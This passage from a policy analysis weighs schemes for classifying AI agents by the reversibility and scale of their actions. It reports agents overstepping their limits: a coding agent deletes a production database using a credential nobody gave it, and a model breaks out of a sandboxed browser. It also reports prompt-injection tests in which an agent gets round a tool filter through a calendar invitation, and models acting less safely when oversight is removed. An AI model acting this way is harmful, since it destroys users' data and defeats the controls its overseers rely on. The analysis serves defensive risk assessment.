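One of the $47,000 bills in the Cyera collection came from an agent caught in a loop, which made 2.3 million calls to a paid service over a weekend at about two cents each. No single call was large enough to merit attention. A spending limit of $200, which Halamish and Tokarev suggest as the scale of a contained loss, would have stopped the agent after roughly 10,000 calls. The shared-fault formula applies here as it did to Knight Capital, though the loss was smaller and took longer to build up.

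The deletion of 48,218 files falls somewhere between the two. The agent deleted an average of 468 files a second, so a cap of 100 deletions a minute would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second if the cap counted each file. But a single command can delete a folder and everything in it. If the agent used one, a cap that counted commands would have recorded one action and would not have stopped it. A limit on volume therefore has to count the items affected, and has to run somewhere that can detect them, such as the file system.

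Accidents caused by a single request still add up across all of a model's customers. Every firm that connects its tests to its live database creates the same hazard, and Wang and colleagues showed that agents on current models repeatedly cause accidents in this setup. Each firm sees only its own accident, but the model's developer could see a pattern if customers reported theirs, as Cigna could with its refusals.

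Firms have effective remedies. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the five models caused no harm when the user had to confirm an action, or when software tracked where data came from and went. Restating the rule to the agent left most of the harm in place. This supports Crane's complaint that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the barrier has to be in the systems the agent calls. A person who has to confirm every request will soon stop reading them, as the doctors at Cigna apparently did. Confirmation is more likely to work if a firm requires it only for the few actions that are hard to undo.

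### Where the tiers put a coding agent

Unlike Robodebt and PxDx, a coding agent built on a large language model is clearly an AI system under the EU AI Act. It still isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list writing and running software, and a car rental database isn't critical infrastructure under the Act. Cursor's maker would therefore have no duty under Article 14 to provide human oversight.

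A coding agent may well run on a model in the top risk tier. The developer may apply its strictest safeguards to that model, and the EU AI Act may class it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. But both classifications concern dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens does not stop an agent from deleting a storage volume.

| Scheme | Class of the PocketOS agent | Would the class have brought a relevant safeguard? |
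|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, by use | Not high-risk | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Possibly systemic risk | Unlikely, since the listed risks are different |
| Frontier safety frameworks | Possibly the highest tier then in use | Unlikely, since the safeguards target weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage |
| California's SB 53 | Covered developer, but no critical incident | No, the loss was far below $1 billion |

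Monitoring for misaligned behaviour, which some frameworks require for strong models, is a possible exception. An agent using a credential nobody gave it is much like the behaviour such monitoring is meant to detect. But OpenAI's 30-minute target for raising an alert would have been far too slow, and its rule covers the company's own training and testing, not a customer's database.

One could argue that no new tier is needed. The data was restored in both confirmed cases in the table, Railway changed its interface within days, and neither loss came near those at Knight Capital. Suppliers also have a strong reason to fix faults that lead customers to complain to millions of readers. These are fair reasons not to put every coding agent in the high-risk class, which would burden a student's homework helper as much as an agent with access to a hospital's records.

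It is less convincing as a reason to do nothing. Railway had already built the 48-hour delay but hadn't applied it to the interface that programs use, much as CrowdStrike tested its program code more carefully than its detection rules. PocketOS also did roughly what its suppliers recommended, using a leading model and written safety rules. It did not know that a token for managing web domains could delete a production database, and neither a capability test nor a list of uses would have revealed this.

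## Proposals to classify AI agents by what their actions do

PocketOS might have found the dangerous token if it had listed everything its agent could reach and what each step could do. Several proposals from 2026 would sort AI agents by whether anyone can undo their actions, whom the actions affect and what would stop them. The most detailed is the Agent Reliability Profile, which Hsu and colleagues circulated as a working draft in September and the non-profit MLCommons sponsors.

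A Profile describes one agent as one firm has set it up. The same product would need separate Profiles for a test environment and a system with live customer data. Each Profile includes a testable claim that the agent works reliably within stated limits.

### The four axes

Hsu and colleagues describe those limits along four axes:

- The autonomy tier, from T0 to T4, records how much the agent does by itself and who takes over when it can't continue. At T0 it only reads and suggests. At T4 it acts without anyone's approval at the time, and software blocks anything outside its limits.
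- The operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars, is the setting: the task, the data, the customers, the country and the cost of failure. It does roughly the job of the EU's list of high-risk uses.
- The action classes are the kinds of step the agent may take, together with a list of those it may not.
- The control envelope is the set of safeguards around the agent, such as approval steps, passwords with narrow powers and a way to reverse changes. The draft's catalogue has 55 of them.

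The draft gives the example of a coding agent that may read code, run tests, draft changes and propose them for review. It may not merge or deploy code, alter access controls or touch secrets such as passwords. A person approves every merge. The Profile lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the safeguards change materially.

An agent qualifies for T2, a low autonomy tier, only if a person approves every material action and the approval logs show that reviewers take their time and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. Hsu and colleagues also suggest testing reviewers with harmless but wrong proposals, which software would intercept, to see how many they catch. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent counts as T3, where a person steps in only when the agent asks. An agent whose reviewers signed as quickly as Cigna's doctors reportedly did would lose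 its T2 rating.

### Twelve classes of action

The action classes run from reading to creating new agents.

| Class | Examples | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read | Search transactions or policies | Nothing to undo |
| A2 Analyse | Score, simulate | Nothing to undo |
| A3 Draft for a person | Memos, code, e-mails | Fully |
| A4 Recommend or route | Set priorities, suggest a decision | Fully |
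| A5 Write to internal records | Case notes, customer database updates | Yes |
| A6 Commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Partly |
| A7 Communicate outside | Notify a customer, publish | Hardly |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade with time to cancel | Partly |
| A9 Move funds | Release a wire transfer | No |
| A10 File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | No, and it has legal effect |
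| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to production | No, and it adds to other risks |
| A12 Delegate | Create agents, pass on credentials | Amplifies other risks |

The order mostly follows how hard the actions are to undo. Hsu and colleagues also rank by consequence, which is presumably why a bounded transaction ranks above an e-mail to a customer, although the transaction is easier to undo. Actions in the top two classes increase what an agent can do next.

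On this axis alone, Hsu and colleagues rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read below an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. The reading agent may run for days without supervision, but it changes nothing that would need to be restored. Once the bank has sent a wire, it may never get the money back, and one-click approval offers little protection if the person clicking has stopped reading the drafts. A capability test would probably rank the reading agent higher, because long independent research requires a stronger model than filling in a payment form.

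Drafting for a person is class A3 by itself, which the table lists as fully reversible. The assistant ranks higher in the comparison only if an assessor attributes to it the payment released after the click. Hsu and colleagues don't spell out that step, so two assessors could reasonably classify the same assistant differently.

Deletion does not appear among the examples either. Wiping a storage volume, as the PocketOS agent did, looks like a change to infrastructure (A11). Erasing every entry in a customer database could be classified as an update to internal records (A5), which the table lists as reversible. Hsu and colleagues expect committees to spend time on such boundary cases.

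A Profile might still have missed the PocketOS token. The simplest version compares a firm's documents with its settings, and would flag a password that gives write access where the policy allows only reading. But PocketOS itself was mistaken about what the token allowed. To catch the problem, someone would have had to check the token's actual permissions or test whether the agent would look for passwords.

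### Where volume appears in the Profile

None of the twelve classes depends on how often the agent acts. An agent that refuses a million claims is classified the same way as one that refuses a single claim, because both close cases and notify customers.

Other parts of the proposal cover volume. Alongside the autonomy tier, a Profile includes the agent's "population scope", the range of people it affects. The catalogue of safeguards includes caps on the value, number and speed of transactions; budgets for the steps, time and money an agent may use in a session; and rate limits across sessions.

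However, the Profile only records which safeguards a firm has chosen and tests whether they work. The SEC's market access rule, by contrast, requires a broker to set limits before it sends orders. A firm with no cap could apparently still produce a valid Profile, as long as the Profile didn't list one. The changes that ordinarily cancel a Profile include a new use, a more consequential action class and a model update that could alter tested behaviour, but not a tenfold rise in the number of actions.

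Even so, recording the caps would be useful, because the shared-fault formula uses them as inputs. Suppose a Profile records that a benefits agent can refuse at most five claims a minute and that staff can stop it within an hour. A fault that made every refusal wrong could then affect at most 300 people, for a total of €150,000 at €500 each. A supervisor could work that out without knowing anything about the model.

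### What US bank guidance leaves out

Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. He and his colleagues present the Profile partly as a way to fill a gap in supervision. They note in the draft that US guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from relying on a faulty or misused model, excludes generative and agentic AI.

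The Federal Reserve issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and place both outside the guidance's scope. In the same footnote, they tell banks to use their own risk management to choose controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover.

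The exclusion has a limited effect because the guidance isn't binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance also excludes simple software. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories, and it leaves out simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. If a bank ran something like the benefits script, the guidance would not cover it because it is too simple. The guidance would also not cover an AI agent doing the same work, because agents are too new, but it would cover an ordinary statistical model used for the same decisions.

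For the models it covers, the guidance includes some of the right factors. Banks should consider a model's exposure, which they can measure by the size of the portfolio it affects. They should also assess the combined risk of models that rely on the same data, assumptions or methods, which is close to the problem of shared faults. Complexity also counts as a source of risk, but a bank can rate a complex model as immaterial if little depends on it.

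Hsu and colleagues say that the exclusion created a vacuum in supervisors' expectations. That was a fair description in April, when the OCC promised only a request for information about banks' use of AI in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The gap has since narrowed. The OCC has published a framework for examiners that covers agents and includes illustrative risk tiers (OCC, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state supervisors, whose members oversee about 79 per cent of US banks, published its own questions and risk tiers for examining AI.

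### Schemes that take the highest score

The Profile leaves its users to turn the four axes into risk tiers. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scheme that produces a tier directly. An assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", the scale of potential harm. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, even if the other eleven scores are low.

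ARC also averages the scores, but under its published rules the average never affects the tier. A highest score of 1 makes an agent low-risk, 2 makes it medium-risk, and 3 makes it high-risk, though a separate rating of autonomy can also raise the tier.

Liu and colleagues describe "aggregation risk" as harm through accumulation, which sounds more like volume than their other dimensions do. Its top score, however, goes to agents that aggregate across sessions or by inference, which seems to mean piecing information together rather than repeating an action. The lowest score for "temporal coupling" goes to "isolated, independent actions", a description that fits a million separate refusals. Blast radius comes closer to measuring volume, since its top score goes to agents whose potential harm is company-wide or reaches the public.

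ARC would still put a benefits agent in its high-risk tier, even at ten refusals a year, because an agent that decides claims without real-time oversight scores 3 on autonomy. The scheme is strict enough to catch many high-volume systems without counting their actions, but it also catches many other systems. Liu and colleagues apply it to seven typical agents and rate four as high-risk and three as medium-risk, including a tool that only suggests code to a programmer.

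Liu and colleagues' score for transaction agents also seems wrong. They describe these agents as executing purchases, payments and claims, which by their own criteria should score 3 for the authority to act. Their worked example gives the agents 1, the score for read-only or advisory tools, and ranks them below a decision-support tool that can't act. Liu and colleagues say the scores are illustrative. They also cite SR 26-2 as a reason why a customer-facing transaction agent should never be low-risk, although they note earlier that the guidance doesn't cover agents.

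*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) proposes the Action-Graded Severity Scale, which grades agents on what they have done rather than what they might do. The scale is meant for tests in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document or e-mail that the agent reads. An agent that does nothing harmful gets L0. A harmful action that affects only the user gets L2 if it is reversible and L3 if it isn't. Actions that affect another person or shared data get L4, and those that give somebody new access get L5.

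An agent's overall grade is the grade of its worst action. The exception is L6, which requires at least two actions of increasing severity, as when an agent sends a file to an attacker and then deletes the evidence. If an agent irreversibly deletes a thousand of the user's files one after another, each deletion is L3, and so is the overall grade. The reported loss of 48,218 project files would get the same grade as the loss of one.

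The automatic version of the scale also leaves out ordinary mistakes. It counts an action as harmful only if it matches the attacker's stated goal, so the PocketOS deletion, which had no attacker, would be L0. An assessor could apply the same levels to accidents by hand.

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) test models instead of classifying agents. They took 157 recorded sessions in which an agent ran into an unintended risk, cut each one off at the point of decision, varied one feature at a time, and asked 20 models for the next step. The six features include oversight, reversibility and scale. Scale is the number of separate people or things that one action affects, so 10,000 separate e-mails each count as small even though a single e-mail to 10,000 employees counts as large.

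A hypothetical benefits agent shows how little these schemes change with volume.

| Scheme | Ten refusals a year | A million refusals a year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Reliability Profile | Closes cases (A6) and notifies customers (A7) | The same classes, with a wider population scope |
| ARC | High risk | High risk |
| Severity Scale, if extended to mistakes | L4, since each refusal affects another person | L4 |
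| AURA-Eval's "scale" | One person per action | One person per action |

### Counting the steps between checks

Nagaraj and Lee do put the number of actions into their formula. They adapt the one that banks use for bad loans and estimate an agent's expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its blast radius. The probability depends on how many consequential steps the agent takes before someone reviews its work:

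probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Here h is the chance that any one step is harmful and T is the number of steps. If h is one in 1,000, the probability of at least one harmful step is about 1 per cent after ten steps, 9.5 per cent after a hundred and 63 per cent after a thousand.

Unlike the other schemes, this one treats the interval between checks as a measure of risk. Nagaraj and Lee say that when h is small, doubling the number of steps raises the probability "super-linearly", or more than twofold. Under their formula, the probability slightly less than doubles, from 0.996 per cent for ten steps to 1.98 per cent for twenty.

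Like the chance of an error per year, this probability is a poor measure when volume is high. Between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, it rises only from 63 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, while the expected number of harmful steps rises from one to ten. The formula suits a long task that one bad step would ruin. For a stream of separate refusals, an assessor should use the expected number of errors, h × T, instead.

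Their model measures blast radius by what an agent could reach under stress, including through permissions that nobody normally uses. By that standard, PocketOS's agent had a large blast radius before it did anything wrong. They also warn against estimating the three factors separately and multiplying the averages, because one attack can make a harmful action more likely, harder to detect and wider in its effects at the same time. In their simulation, which used illustrative inputs, the true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

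### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers dealt with a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as a program that shuts off a boiler when the pressure rises too far. It has four safety integrity levels, each with a target for dangerous failures, listed by the testing company Intertek (2026). The unit for these targets depends on how often the equipment needs the protection.

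| Level | Rarely used: chance of failure each time | Often or constantly used: failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 per billion to 1 per 100 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100 million to 1 per 10 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 per 10 million to 1 per million hours |
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 per million to 1 per 100,000 hours |

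The standard calls each occasion a demand. In *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the dividing line as one demand a year. At that frequency, the two columns give nearly the same failure rate. A year has 8,760 hours, so a level 2 system fails about once in 114 to 1,140 years by the right-hand column, and once in 100 to 1,000 years by the left-hand column.

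Above that frequency, a target per demand becomes far too lenient. Suppose a factory accepts one boiler accident in 2,000 years and needs the shut-off once every ten years. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* divides the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate to get the permitted chance of failure. Here that is 1/2,000 divided by 1/10, or 1 in 200, which is level 2. If the factory needed the shut-off a thousand times a year, a system with that chance of failure would fail five times a year. To keep to one accident in 2,000 years, the factory would need a system that fails at most once in 17.5 million hours, which is level 3. This target stays the same however often the boiler needs the shut-off.

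The benefits script shows how much it matters whether failures are counted per action or per hour. It makes one error in 10,000 refusals, which would meet level 3, the second strictest, if it ran less than once a year. But it makes about 114 refusals an hour, which means an error about every 88 hours. Level 1, the loosest, allows at most one failure in 100,000 hours, so the script's hourly error rate is more than 1,000 times too high.

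These targets are for failures that can injure or kill people, and nobody would apply them to a €500 refusal, but the change of unit still applies. An agency that accepts a hundred wrong refusals a year can allow one error in 10,000 if it refuses a million claims, but only one in 100,000 if it refuses ten million. An hourly or yearly target therefore requires a busier system to be more accurate, while a target per action allows a system that acts ten times as often to do ten times the harm and keep the same rating.

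A paper from the Norwegian university NTNU and the research institute SINTEF notes that IEC 61511, a related standard, allows either unit for systems with more than one demand a year and gives no guidance on how to choose. AI providers could exploit the same freedom. A failure rate also doesn't measure how many people each failure affects. If one faulty update makes a system refuse everybody for a night, an assessor might count that as a single failure. An agency would therefore still need a limit on speed or on the number of people affected.

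### The work of classifying every agent

Each deployment has to be classified separately by its actions, and a firm may have a great many deployments. Hsu and colleagues report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on its internal platform. If each employee built one agent (an assumed figure), Profiles that lapse after a month would need 240,000 renewals a year, which would take 40,000 hours at ten minutes each.

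Hsu and colleagues would reduce this in two ways. Software could compile the simplest Profile, Level 1, from a firm's own documents and settings. A platform could also have its own Profile that limits what any agent built there can do, and those agents would inherit the limit. If the limit fails once, every Profile that relies on it becomes void. This reveals shared faults that separate assessments wouldn't, but it also makes all those Profiles depend on one claim being true.

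A Level 1 Profile takes little effort because it involves no testing. At Level 2 the firm tests its own agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor does. A firm with thousands of agents would probably leave most of them at Level 1, where a mistaken belief like PocketOS's about its token could go uncorrected. Firms with old systems may not be able to list every tool an agent can use. Hsu and colleagues plan to measure the effort and would stop if Profiles took too much of it or didn't help with decisions.

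### Dangers that involve no action

Neither the Profile nor the Severity Scale would capture one of the main dangers for which AI companies wrote their capability thresholds, which is that a model could explain to someone how to make a pathogen. The model would only be producing text, which the Profile treats as drafting for a person and therefore fully reversible. The Severity Scale always rates read-only tools L0.

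The same weakness affects private data. Nobody can make an outsider forget a leaked medical record, so the leak fails Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. Hsu and colleagues concede that their table ignores leaks and theft, and they add a separate rating for the sensitivity of the data an agent can read. This rating can considerably raise the assessed risk of a read-only agent. ARC handles this better because it classifies any agent with access to regulated data as high-risk.

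Capability also affects which actions an agent can take. A firm can list the actions it intends to permit, but a strong model may get past those limits, as OpenAI's Astra did when it broke out of a well-defended browser in a test. Hsu and colleagues want software to enforce the limits and testers to attack them, but how hard the testers must try depends on how capable the agent is. Action classes can therefore supplement capability thresholds but can't replace them.

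### Splitting and swapping actions

Many small actions can add up to a large one without exceeding a limit on individual actions. If a firm requires approval for payments above €10,000, an agent could move €990,000 without approval by making a hundred payments of €9,900. This could happen without any intent to evade the rule, for example if the agent paid invoices in instalments. A cap on the daily total, which the Profile's catalogue includes, would stop this. But the agent could then spread the payments over several sessions or other agents, so the firm has to apply the cap to their combined total. FINRA found that some brokers fail to combine a customer's orders in this way.

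Hsu and colleagues deal with part of this problem. If one agent retrieves data, a second prepares a payment and a third submits it, the Profile for the whole system must record that together they can move funds. Like the European Commission's rule on linked components, this requirement doesn't account for the combined effect of repeating the same step many times.

An agent can also replace a forbidden action with a different one. Owiredu-Ashley tested GPT-4o mini, a small older model, with a filter that removed dangerous tools such as e-mail. Hidden instructions succeeded in 40 per cent of the sessions without the filter and appeared to succeed in none of the 55 sessions with it. In one filtered session, however, the agent sent the attacker's message by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event. The original test checked only for e-mails, so it recorded a successful defence. A cap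 on e-mails would also have missed the invitation, so limits have to apply to effects, such as contacting an outsider, rather than to particular tools.

### Few trials so far

Nobody has published a Profile of a real agent or shown that Profiles predict accidents. Hsu and colleagues say the next step is empirical, and they would first test whether two institutions describe the same agent in the same words. The ARC paper gives illustrative scores and lists subjective scoring as a main limitation.

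Owiredu-Ashley's tests were narrow, covering 410 sessions in one simulated office with four models and one type of attack. Three of the models never did anything harmful. With GPT-4o mini, a defence that marks outside text as untrusted lowered the success rate of attacks from 48 to 40 per cent, but the number of sessions at L5 or L6 rose from one to three out of 50. Owiredu-Ashley presents this as evidence that the defence makes the worst cases worse, but a difference of two sessions could easily be chance.

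The finding about consistency is stronger. Three AI models from different companies graded 188 of the sessions without seeing the automatic grades, and they agreed closely (0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). This suggests assessors can apply the levels for single actions consistently. But all three graded every L6 session as L4, which reflected the worst action but missed the escalation. Escalation is the only part of the scale that considers more than one action.

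Shang and colleagues have the largest set of results, with 1,249 test items. The leading models acted unsafely in 5 to 7 per cent of cases where there was a safe way to do what the user asked, and in 27 to 40 per cent of cases where there was none and the agent should have stopped or proposed something else. Across the models, unsafe actions in this second group were most common when Shang and colleagues had reduced oversight (60 per cent) or increased the number of people or things affected (57 per cent).

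Those two figures overstate the effect of scale. Among cases that a model had handled safely in their original form, removing oversight made 45 out of 86 unsafe, while increasing the scale made only 14 out of 78 unsafe. Much of the 57 per cent probably comes from situations that the models already handled badly. The judges were also AI models, and they agreed with people about safety 79 per cent of the time in a check.

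The result on oversight matters most for systems that act often, because firms remove human checks from those systems to save money. In these tests, models were no more careful when nobody was going to review their actions. However, Shang and colleagues tested only the next decision, so their results can't show how errors build up over thousands of actions.
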